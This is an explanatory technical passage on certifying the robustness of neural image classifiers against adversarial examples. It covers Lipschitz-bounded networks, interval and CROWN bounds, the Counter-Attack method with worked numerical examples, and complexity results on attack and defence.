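Online certification seems to check the wrong input. If an attacker has altered an image x₀ into x, the system receives x but not x₀. It can check the inputs around x, but the user wants to know whether the alteration changed the class of x₀.

The check works because distance is symmetric. If the attacker changed x₀ by at most δ to get x, then x₀ is within δ of x. A certificate at x proves that every input within δ of x, including x₀, has the same class as x. So f(x₀) = f(x), and the alteration did not change the class. Marro and Lombardi (2023) make the equivalent point in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that if x is an adversarial example for x₀, then x₀ is one for x, so a sound check at x cannot pass.

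In Izza and Marques-Silva's one-number classifier, for example, the class switches at 0.6946. Suppose δ is 0.1 and an attacker moves an input from 0.65 to 0.72, which changes its class. The check covers 0.62 to 0.82, which includes the switching point, so the system issues a warning. If the attacker instead moves an input from 0.75 to 0.85, the check covers 0.75 to 0.95, where the class is constant. The system issues a certificate, and the original input did have the same class.

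The original input does not need to qualify for a certificate. In the second case, 0.75 would have received a warning because it is within 0.1 of the switching point. Conversely, an unaltered 0.8 receives a certificate, but an attacker can move it to 0.75, which receives a warning. An original input must be more than 2δ from every input of another class to guarantee a certificate after any change of up to δ. A system under attack may therefore issue fewer certificates than its offline rate suggests, but those it issues remain valid.

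The symmetry argument fails if the attacker changes the input by more than δ. Moving the input from 0.6 to 0.85 changes the class, yet 0.85 still receives a certificate. The certificate holds for inputs within 0.1 of 0.85, but the original input, 0.6, is outside that range.

### What users can conclude

With a sound procedure, three of the four combinations of answer and fact are possible:

| | Property holds at x | Property fails at x |
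|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The procedure has proved it | Impossible |
| Warning | The procedure has missed a valid proof | No proof exists |

A complete procedure with unlimited time would find a proof whenever one exists. In practice, users often cannot tell whether a warning was issued because the property is violated or because the procedure missed a proof, unless it also supplies a counterexample. Mangal and colleagues state that a failed check comes with no guarantee.

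A warning does not show that an attack took place, because an unaltered photograph near the boundary between two classes also receives one. Marro and Lombardi point out that the share of inputs with warnings can range from none to all, depending on how robust the model is. A certificate does not show that the input is unaltered, because an attacker may have altered the image without changing its class. Lorenz and colleagues write at one point that an online certificate can guarantee an unaltered input, but the symmetry argument supports only the weaker claim they make elsewhere, that manipulation of the specified kind could not have changed the outcome.

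A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct either, because a classifier can be locally robust at an image that it labels wrongly. The share of predictions with a certificate can therefore exceed the model's accuracy, as Lorenz and colleagues note. If 700 of 1,000 test images receive certificates and the model classifies 650 of those correctly, verified accuracy is 65%, and about 93% of the certified predictions are correct.

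In practice, a certificate may still be a sign of a correct answer. Mangal and colleagues report that models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate at inputs where they are locally robust. This observed tendency may not extend to unusual inputs. For example, an image of random noise can receive a certificate if the model assigns the same class to all images near it. *Playing it Safe* (2019) trains a classifier and its region of abstention together, and the resulting classifiers usually abstain on pure noise. That behaviour is useful, but the definition of a certified enforcer does not require it.

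### A model that always warns

A procedure that returns C(x) = 0 for every input is sound, because it never issues a certificate and so never issues a false one. Attaching it to any network produces a model that meets the definition of certified enforcement but is useless. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that their condition has the same loophole, since a model that labels every input ⊥ satisfies it.

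Real systems can come close to this. The network that Melis and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples was accurate, but its verified accuracy was roughly zero. With the same verifier and time limit, almost every prediction would carry a warning.

The label "certified" therefore means little without the share of inputs that receive certificates. That share alone is not enough, because a classifier that always answers "cat" can receive a certificate for every input. Verified accuracy reveals both problems because it counts only certified inputs that are classified correctly. It is zero for a model that always warns, and 10% for one that always answers "cat" if the test set has ten equally common classes, including cats.

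### The cost of a fallback

A system that can issue warnings needs a fallback for handling the inputs that trigger them. Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into two groups. The first group, which includes simpler, more robust models and hand-written rules, still gives an answer, but a less useful one on average. The second preserves the quality of the answers but takes longer, needs extra resources or gives no answer. For example, a login system may refuse access, a self-driving car may ask the driver to take over, and an app store may send a suspicious program to a human reviewer.

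For the first group, they calculate the average usefulness of the whole system from the share a of inputs with warnings:

u(total) = (1 − a) · u(model) + a · u(fallback)

If the model is right 95% of the time, the fallback is right 60% of the time, and 35% of inputs receive warnings and go to the fallback, the system is right about 83% of the time. This calculation uses the model's average performance over all inputs. If the model does better on inputs with certificates, the fallback receives harder inputs than average, so engineers should measure each part on the inputs it will handle.

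For fallbacks that use extra resources, the average cost is:

c(total) = c(model) + a · c(fallback)

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input. Even if only 1% of inputs receive warnings, having a person review those inputs raises the average time per input to 11 times that of the model alone. If 35% receive warnings, the average rises to 351 times.

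Much of this effort can go to predictions that were already correct. At δ = 2/255, the easily verified network of Melis and colleagues classified about 14% of the test images correctly but without a certificate. Its verified accuracy was about 65%, so at most about 35% of the images could have received warnings, and at least about two in five of those warnings would have been for correct predictions.

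*Playing it Safe* recommends abstaining in applications where this is less harmful than a wrong answer. Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on how often predictions with warnings are wrong. If one in ten is wrong and a review costs €2, reviewing them all pays off only when a mistake costs more than €20, even if the reviewer is always right. Attackers can also overload the reviewers by triggering warnings, without changing any predicted class.

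## Computing certificates from bounds on the output

How often a system needs its fallback depends partly on how its procedure C searches for a proof. A common approach is to bound how far the network's scores can move when the input changes by at most δ. If no movement within the bounds would change the winning class, the system issues a certificate. Engineers can calculate such a bound once, before deployment, so that certification adds almost no computation at inference time. The system can also calculate new bounds for every input, which takes longer, but these bounds only have to account for the network's behaviour near that input.

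### A bound fixed before deployment

Consider a classifier with a single score f(x) that answers "zero" if the score is positive and "not zero" otherwise. Suppose the model is globally robust, so any two inputs within δ of each other have scores that differ by at most ε. Francobaldi uses this guarantee to certify individual predictions:

certificate, if f(x) > ε or f(x) < −ε
warning, if −ε ≤ f(x) ≤ ε

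If f(x) is above ε, every input within δ of x has a score of at least f(x) − ε, which is positive, so the class does not change. The same reasoning with the signs reversed applies when f(x) is below −ε.

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, if an image has a score of 2.3, all images within 0.05 of it have scores between 1.3 and 3.3, so the system issues a certificate. If the score is 0.4, the scores of nearby images could range from −0.6 to 1.4, so the system issues a warning. The scores are logits, so the band from −1 to 1 corresponds to predicted probabilities between about 27% and 73%.

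The check compares a score that the network has already computed with a fixed number, so the time it takes does not depend on the size of the network. The check is conservative because ε has to be large enough for wherever in the input space the score changes fastest, even though the score may barely change near a particular image. If the scores around the second image range only from 0.3 to 0.5, its prediction is robust but still gets a warning.

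A smaller ε narrows the warning band, but it also forces the scores to change more slowly, so more of them may end up inside the band. Doubling every score of a model doubles the ε it satisfies and leaves every certificate unchanged, so the certificates depend on the size of the scores relative to ε. This may be why Francobaldi found no clear trend in verified accuracy when he varied ε from 0.75 to 1.25.

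### Many classes and the reject output

With more than two classes, the procedure has to compare the winning score with every rival. GloRo networks, Leino and colleagues' models with the extra answer ⊥, do this with Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If the score of class i has the constant Kᵢ, it can therefore change by at most Kᵢ·δ within distance δ of x.

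In the worst case, the score of the predicted class j falls by Kⱼ·δ while the score of a rival i rises by Kᵢ·δ. A GloRo network computes an extra output that allows for this:

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·δ over all rivals i

The network answers with class j only if yⱼ is greater than y⊥. Otherwise it answers ⊥.

Suppose the scores are 5.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "truck", each with a Lipschitz constant of 5, and δ is 0.1. The allowance is (5 + 5) × 0.1 = 1, so y⊥ is 4.2. This is below 5.0, so the network answers "cat" with a certificate. If the score for "dog" were 4.3, y⊥ would be 5.3 and the network would answer ⊥, even though "cat" would still have the highest score.

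The allowance is often too generous, because two scores rarely move in opposite directions at full speed. Leino and colleagues therefore also describe a tighter version that limits the slope of the difference between two scores. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks of this kind, instead calculate how large a change a prediction can withstand. For the L₂ distance, the answer is:

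certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. The factor √2 appears because moving the list by a distance d changes the gap between two of its entries by at most √2·d. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.35, so the prediction gets a certificate for any smaller δ.

A large gap guarantees little if L is unknown. In an example from the tutorial, an ordinary image classifier had a gap of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network with a known L of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

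### Keeping the Lipschitz constant small

The usual upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the constants of its layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. For ReLU, the constant is 1. Two linear layers that stretch differences by at most 2 and 3 therefore give a bound of 6. The true constant may be smaller, because consecutive layers may stretch different directions the most.

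This slack multiplies from layer to layer. Leino and colleagues obtained a bound of more than ten million for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, and could not certify any test image with it. The bound for a GloRo network was 15.8. A search for steep places in that network found slopes of up to 11.0, so the bound was fairly tight.

The difference comes from GloRo training, which treats ⊥ as an additional class that is never the right answer. The loss penalises both misclassified images and correct answers that the network cannot certify, so gradient descent reduces the Lipschitz bound and widens the gaps between scores. The weights are fixed after training, so the bound needs to be calculated only once. If the software computes a true upper bound, the certificates need no further analysis. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 and 2,516 seconds for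 two earlier methods that analyse each image separately.

Leino and colleagues prove that relying on one global slope need not sacrifice many certificates. If a network allows certificates at some finite set of inputs with slopes measured near each input, another network exists that assigns the same classes and allows certificates at all of them with a single global slope. The theorem doesn't show that training will find that network. In their CIFAR-10 network, the slopes they found near individual images averaged 3.7, about a quarter of the global bound that the procedure had to use.

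More recent designs limit the Lipschitz constant of every layer to 1, so the product is also at most 1. According to Brau and colleagues, many of them use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A penalty during training makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal, so it gives no strict bound. Designers get a strict bound by computing the weights with a formula that always yields a suitable matrix, or by using a training algorithm that keeps the matrices orthogonal. Even then, the certificates can be tiny unless the training loss also rewards large gaps between scores.

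### Intervals computed for each input

Interval bound propagation starts from the input the system has just received. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that this simple method could outperform more sophisticated ones when training takes it into account.

The method replaces each input value by an interval that extends δ on either side, then passes the intervals through the network. For a linear layer with weights W and constants b, it works with the midpoints m and half-widths r of the intervals:

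new midpoints = W·m + b
new half-widths = |W|·r

|W| contains the weights without their minus signs, because a change in either direction could be the harmful one. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the method simply applies it to both ends of each interval. At the output, the procedure subtracts the highest possible score of each rival from the lowest possible score of the predicted class. If every result is positive, the system issues a certificate. The calculation costs about as much as two ordinary predictions.

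Here is a network small enough to work by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
margin = h₁ + h₂ − 0.7

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the only other class. At the input (1.0, 0.5), h₁ and h₂ are both 0.5, and the margin is 0.3.

| | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| x₂ | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| h₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
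| h₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Interval bound on the margin | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| True range of the margin | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

With δ = 0.05, the lower bound is positive (0.1), so the system issues a certificate. With δ = 0.1, the lower bound is −0.1, so the system issues a warning, although the true margin never falls below 0.1.

The cause is the same as in the earlier example of an incomplete verifier, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The method bounds each ReLU separately, then adds bounds that no single input can reach together. Here h₁ reaches its minimum of 0.3 only if x₂ is 0.6, and h₂ reaches its minimum only if x₂ is 0.4.

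### Linear bounds

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reduces this loss with a procedure called CROWN. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines instead of two numbers. It then substitutes these lines layer by layer, working backwards from the output, until it has upper and lower bounds on the output that are linear in the original inputs. A simple formula gives the extremes of these linear bounds within distance δ of an input.

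In the example with δ = 0.1, the inputs to both ReLUs lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and substitution gives:

margin = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.7 = 2x₁ − 1.7

The x₂ terms cancel. Since x₁ is at least 0.9, the margin is at least 0.1, and CROWN yields the certificate that the interval method did not.

When the input z to a ReLU can be either positive or negative, straight lines only approximate the function. If z lies between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is exactly 1, so CROWN finds the true upper limit, where intervals gave 2. But at z = 0 the upper line gives 0.5 when the true value is 0, and in deep networks such errors add up.

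Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU, so any of these can serve as the lower line. CROWN selects a slope for each neuron and certified distances up to 26% larger than an earlier method that used the same slope for both lines. It also handles curved activation functions such as the sigmoid. In 2018, it took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons, which is slow for a live system.

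*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces CROWN-IBP, which combines the two calculations. It uses intervals to bound the hidden layers, then a single backward pass with straight lines to bound the final margins. The computation needed for the backward pass grows with the number of outputs, which is small for most classifiers. In the example, intervals are enough to show that both ReLU inputs are positive, and the backward pass then gives 2x₁ − 1.7, so CROWN-IBP also certifies the prediction at δ = 0.1.

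### Training the network to suit the bounds

On an ordinary network, fast bounds are usually too loose to prove anything useful, so Gowal and colleagues include them in the training loss. One part of the loss measures the usual error, and the other measures the error for a worst-case list of scores, in which the correct class has its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. Training starts with δ = 0 and increases it slowly, because loose bounds early on make training unstable. This eventually produces weights for which even the simple intervals are fairly tight.

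A network trained with one bounding method can be much harder to verify with another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with interval bounds at δ = 0.3. When they verified it with intervals, 10.68% of test images were misclassified or lacked a proof. With CROWN, which is generally tighter, 65.26% were misclassified or lacked a proof. One likely reason is that CROWN's lower line for ReLU can fall below zero, whereas an interval for ReLU never does. A deployed system should therefore certify with the kind of bound used in training, or try several kinds, since one valid proof is enough.

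Training computes these margins using the correct class. A live system does not know the correct class, so it uses the predicted class instead. The correct class is known for a test set, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), which still uses CROWN-IBP as one of its certified defences, measures verified accuracy by counting an image as certified only when the correct class provably scores higher than every other class.

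### SMiLE and CROWN-IBP on handwritten zeros

Francobaldi compared the two approaches on a simple task, deciding whether an MNIST image shows a zero. He trained SMiLE models to satisfy global robustness, so computing their certificates required only the comparison with ε, while CROWN-IBP computed new bounds for each image. He used an ordinary network as a baseline. The table gives results on 1,000 test images for three of the five distances he tried, with ε = 1 for SMiLE.

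| δ (L∞) | Model | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 99.5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | CROWN-IBP | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | SMiLE | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 90.4% | 0% |
| 0.05 | CROWN-IBP | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.05 | SMiLE | 98.2% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| 0.10 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 66.8% | 0% |
| 0.10 | CROWN-IBP | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
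| 0.10 | SMiLE | 96.0% | 91.9% | 90.3% |

SMiLE's figures are high partly because about 90% of the images do not show a zero. A model that gives every image a score of −2 would therefore have a verified accuracy of about 90% with ε = 1. At δ = 0.05, SMiLE closes roughly half of the gap between this constant model and a perfect one, and CROWN-IBP closes more than nine tenths of it. At δ = 0.10, the three SMiLE models reach between 90.3% and 90.8%, which is no real improvement on the constant model. Their clean accuracy of 94% to 97% suggests that they still classify many zeros correctly, but too few of their correct predictions are certified to raise verified accuracy much above 90%. Separate figures for zeros and other digits would have made this clearer.

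Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi report that SMiLE predicted and certified the test set in 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.20 seconds for CROWN-IBP. The ordinary network needed 0.02 seconds for the predictions alone. But even CROWN-IBP took at most about 11 milliseconds per image, which would be fast enough for many uses. Training took an average of 7,717 seconds for SMiLE and 14,138 for CROWN-IBP, compared with 136 for the ordinary network.

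Francobaldi expected SMiLE to lose accuracy because it limits the change in the score over the entire input space, including images of random noise that nobody may ever submit. CROWN-IBP encourages robustness only around the training images. In return for any lost accuracy, SMiLE's users get a guarantee about all pairs of inputs as well as the certificates.

GloRo would have been a closer competitor, since it also relies on a bound fixed in advance. Leino and colleagues tested it on all ten MNIST digits and verified 62.8% of test images at an L₂ distance of 1.58. A network that always gave the same answer would score about 10%. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.05 moves an image an L₂ distance of 1.4, so GloRo's certificates also cover every L∞ change of up to 0.05. The tasks and distances still differ too much to tell which method is better.

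### Verified accuracy on harder images

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz-bounded networks and randomised smoothing as two leading approaches for the L₂ distance. Randomised smoothing certifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the following results for Lipschitz-bounded networks. The last column gives the best earlier verified accuracy in its comparisons.

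| Image set | δ (L₂) | Clean accuracy | Verified | Best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 40.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
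| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

The earlier ImageNet result of 40.7% came from BRONet, a 2025 network that used generated training images. LipNeXt did not use such images on ImageNet. In 2021, GloRo reached 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. Progress has been steady, but well over half of the ImageNet test images are still misclassified or uncertified.

The distance of 36/255 is also small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an L₂ change of 36/255 spread evenly over them alters each by less than 1/255. To cover every L∞ change of up to 2/255, an L₂ certificate needs a radius of about 111/255. LipNeXt's best verified accuracy at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255 is 55.8%. The easily verified network of Melis and colleagues, trained for the L∞ distance, reached about 65% at an L∞ distance of 2/255.

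Training with interval-based bounds has advanced slowly at the larger L∞ distance of 8/255. Verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 32.0% (Gowal and colleagues, 2018) to 33.1% (CROWN-IBP, 2019) and then 35.8% (Melis and colleagues, 2026). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits this distance from its comparison of such methods because Lipschitz-based networks have clearly led there.

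Published L∞ figures may also overstate what a live system could certify. Melis and colleagues allowed their verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* used complete verification on a cluster with four Nvidia H100 processors per machine. The Lipschitz figures don't have this problem, because each certificate needs only the scores from one ordinary prediction.

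### The size of certifiable networks

The largest LipNeXt models have two billion parameters. Their layers combine orthogonal matrices with two other operations, shifting some of the numbers to neighbouring positions in the image and taking the absolute value of some of them. All three have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the bound for the whole network stays at 1 however many layers it has.

Interval-based training works with much smaller networks. The standard network in that research, which Melis and colleagues also used, has seven layers. Larger networks are difficult because intervals tend to widen with every layer unless training keeps them narrow. Computation is not the obstacle, since propagating intervals takes only about twice as much computation as a prediction.

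More parameters help Lipschitz-bounded networks only up to a point. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised verified accuracy at an L₂ distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making a 32-layer network four times as wide. Deepening another network from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. On the much smaller CIFAR-10, enlarging the network beyond a certain size improved clean accuracy but lowered verified accuracy until they added generated training images. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training data raised verified accuracy by about 5%, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

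Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have attention layers that multiply the input by weights that depend on the input. The slope of these layers can therefore grow without limit, so they have no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed attention layers that avoid this problem, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks, the usual design for images. For text, researchers have adapted Lipschitz bounds to a distance that counts inserted, deleted and replaced symbols. A certificate then gives the number of such edits a prediction can withstand.

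## Searching for a counterexample at inference time

Bounds on the output can prove that a prediction is robust, but when they are inconclusive, users cannot tell whether the network assigns a different class to some input within δ. Searching for a counterexample can resolve this uncertainty. Counter-Attack, which Marro and Lombardi proposed in 2023, runs an adversarial attack on every input the system receives and uses the result to decide whether to return the prediction.

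### How Counter-Attack works

For an input x, the attack looks for the nearest input that the classifier f puts in any other class. The distance to that input, d*(x), is the distance from x to the decision boundary. The system then answers as follows:

g(x) = f(x) with a certificate, if d*(x) > δ
g(x) = a warning, if d*(x) ≤ δ

In the earlier example with two ReLUs, the margin at (1.0, 0.5) is 0.3, and the nearest point where it falls to zero is (0.85, 0.5), 0.15 away. With δ = 0.1, Counter-Attack issues a certificate, although the interval method gave a warning. With δ = 0.2, it issues a warning and can supply a counterexample such as (0.82, 0.5), where the margin is −0.06.

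If the search is exact, any attacker who changes the class by altering an input by δ or less will trigger a warning. Distance is symmetric, so a search from the altered input would find the original input or a nearer counterexample.

Theorem 4.1 is printed with its inequality reversed. It states that attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" the threshold fail. That is false, as the earlier move from 0.6 to 0.85 in the one-number classifier shows. The proof supports the claim for radii of at most the threshold, and Marro and Lombardi use that version later in the paper.

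The same error affects a corollary about other distance measures. The corrected version is that a check with the L∞ distance also stops every attack whose L₂ (straight-line) distance is at most δ, because no single input value can change by more than the L₂ distance. A check with the L₂ distance covers L∞ attacks only up to δ/√n, where n is the number of input values.

Some realistic distances are not symmetric. For example, a spammer may be able to add words to a message easily but not remove the ones that carry its meaning. Marro's earlier thesis on the same method, *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, points out that the check still works if it reverses the direction of the distance. For the spam filter, the check would search for messages that an attacker could have turned into the one received.

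Since a fragile model triggers warnings on most inputs, Marro and Lombardi recommend Counter-Attack as a complement to robust training. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) proves the related result that any detector robust to attacks at distance δ can be converted into a classifier that is similarly robust at distance δ/2, but very slow. A good detector is therefore unlikely to be much easier to obtain than a good classifier.

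### One-sided searches

Exact searches take too long for most networks, but two cheaper kinds of search each preserve half of the guarantee.

A heuristic attack such as PGD may miss the nearest input of another class and return one further away, so it can overestimate d*(x) but never underestimate it. A warning based on an input it found within δ is therefore always justified. However, a failed search does not prove that no such input exists within δ, so a system that treats a failed search as a certificate is unsound.

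A lower bound on d*(x) has the opposite strengths. When the bound is greater than δ, no other class lies within δ, so the certificate is justified. Otherwise, the system issues a warning that may be needless. Interval bounds and CROWN give lower bounds, as does an exact solver that runs out of time after ruling out all distances up to some value. Marro adds another option, an attack that never overestimates the distance by more than a known factor. If that factor were 1.5 and the attack found another class at distance 0.18, the true distance would be at least 0.12, which is enough for a certificate at δ = 0.1.

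Marro and Lombardi note that the two kinds of search can work together. One way to combine them is:

1. Run the heuristic attack. If it finds another class within δ, issue a warning with the counterexample.
2. Otherwise, compute a lower bound. If it is greater than δ, issue a certificate.
3. Otherwise, run a complete verifier until a time limit, and issue a warning marked "undecided" if it does not finish.

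Suppose δ is 0.1, the attack finds another class at 0.12 and the lower bound is 0.09. The true distance is between 0.09 and 0.12, so only the third step can determine whether another class occurs within δ. It can do so without computing the exact distance. The competition verifier α,β-CROWN performs this kind of check, although it can run out of time.

The combined procedure is sound, and its warnings separate predictions known to be fragile from undecided ones.

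### The complexity of attack and defence

Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and attackers have broken most of them, often with small changes to existing attacks. Marro and Lombardi try to explain this through the problems that attackers and defenders have to solve.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for one would yield such a method for every problem in NP. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains all of NP and also problems of the form "is there an A such that every B satisfies some condition?" In these problems, even checking a proposed A is hard, because there are so many Bs.

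| Task | Question to answer | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a ReLU classifier | Is there an input within δ with another class? | NP-complete |
| Train a ReLU classifier to be robust at one input | Are there weights for which every input within δ has the same class? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Run Counter-Attack exactly | Is there an input within δ with another class? | NP-complete |
| Fool Counter-Attack with a change larger than δ | Is there an input with another class whose neighbours within δ all share that class? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

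The attack problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed adversarial example by measuring its distance and running the network. To prove that it is also as hard as any problem in NP, Marro and Lombardi translate 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks. Each rule in a 3-SAT puzzle names three true-or-false variables and a value for each, and a solution must match at least one of those values in every rule.

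ReLU networks can compute such rules. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − a swaps 0 and 1. These two operations are enough to build any logical formula. The network in the proof treats input values above ½ as "true" and all others as "false". The original input has ½ in every position and belongs to class 0. Any other input belongs to class 1 if its values solve the puzzle, and to class 0 otherwise. With δ = ½, an attacker can reach every combination of true and false, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

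Robust training has the form "there are weights such that every nearby input keeps its class". The proof uses a puzzle with two groups of variables, one represented by certain weights and the other by the inputs. The network is robust only if no combination of inputs solves the puzzle for the chosen weights. Francobaldi's statement that enforcement is strictly harder than verification is based on this result.

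The theorem restricts training to a specified set of weights. Without this restriction the problem would be trivial, because a network whose weights are all zero gives every input the same class and is robust everywhere. In practice such a network would be too inaccurate to use, but the theorem does not require accuracy.

Fooling Counter-Attack has the same "there is, for every" form. An attacker who can change the input by more than δ must find an input of another class that also passes the check, so the adversarial example must be locally robust. In the proof, each input value lies between 0 and 1 and encodes two variables. The half of the range it falls in gives the attacker's variable, and its position within that half gives the checker's variable. Since δ is between ¼ and ½, the check around a suitable input covers both settings of the checker's variable without crossing into the other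 half. The attacker therefore needs a choice that works against every setting of the checker's variables.

Against ordinary robust training, the attacker's problem is NP-complete and the defender's is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Counter-Attack thus reverses the attacker's usual advantage, giving the defender the NP-complete problem and an attacker who goes beyond δ the Σ₂ᵖ-complete one.

However, the defender must solve a hard problem for every prediction. Marro and Lombardi show that this is unavoidable, because any classifier that runs in polynomial time can be attacked by solving a problem in NP. Fooling such a classifier therefore cannot be Σ₂ᵖ-hard unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ.

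### What the complexity results leave open

All four results concern the worst case. The proofs use networks built to encode puzzles, and networks trained on photographs may be much easier to attack, train or check. Marro and Lombardi point out that logic problems of the form "there is an x such that for every y" also tend to be much harder in practice than plain satisfiability. They conjecture that the same holds for neural networks, but have not proved it for typical ones.

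Counter-Attack can also be easy to fool when the attacker can change the input by much more than δ. If any change is allowed, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with a clear photograph of a dog, which may well pass the check.

The gap between the classes depends on the conjecture that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. The hierarchy is a series of classes, each containing the one before, that includes P (the problems solvable in polynomial time), NP and Σ₂ᵖ. The conjecture is that each class is strictly larger than the one before, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

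Even if the conjecture is true, complexity may not be the main reason defences fail. Marro's thesis lists other advantages for attackers. They can study a finished defence before choosing an attack and need only one success, while defenders must protect inputs that nobody has seen yet.

NP-completeness alone does not show that a problem needs exponential time. Researchers who drew that conclusion relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n, with a formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean. The hardness of attacking ReLU classifiers therefore no longer supports the claim that attacks or exact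 checks need exponential time in the worst case.

They may still need more than polynomial time. That depends on whether P equals NP, which the refutation leaves open (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Marro and Lombardi's results also stand, because their proofs do not use the refuted hypothesis.

The refutation also doesn't make exact searches faster today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still does an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

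### How close heuristic searches come

Since exact searches are slow, the practical value of Counter-Attack depends on how far heuristic attacks overestimate the distance to the decision boundary. Marro and Lombardi measured this on 2,241 images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three network designs, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, in three ways: ordinarily, on adversarial examples, and on adversarial examples with extra steps that make exact analysis easier.

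UG100 is a collection of adversarial examples that lets researchers compare new attacks with the true optimum. For each image, it includes the nearest input of another class found by any of seven heuristic methods, among them PGD and random noise. It also includes the true L∞ distance to the nearest such input, computed with MIPVerify, an exact solver.

On average, the heuristic distance was 4.1% too high on MNIST and 2.2% too high on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, the figures were 4.7% and 2.0%, so more computation made little difference. The averages hide a pattern in the results for individual networks:

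| Network | Parameters | Overestimate, ordinary training | Overestimate, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.1% | 3.1% |

For all six designs, the overestimate was larger after adversarial training, which matters because Counter-Attack is meant to be used with robust training. The errors are still small. With δ = 0.1, a search that always overestimates the distance by 4% misses only inputs whose true distance is between about 0.096 and 0.1.

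Using several attacks was important because PGD alone overestimated the distance by about 11% on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10. Different attacks fail on different images, so the best result from a group is more reliable. However, leaving out random noise and the simplest gradient attack had almost no effect.

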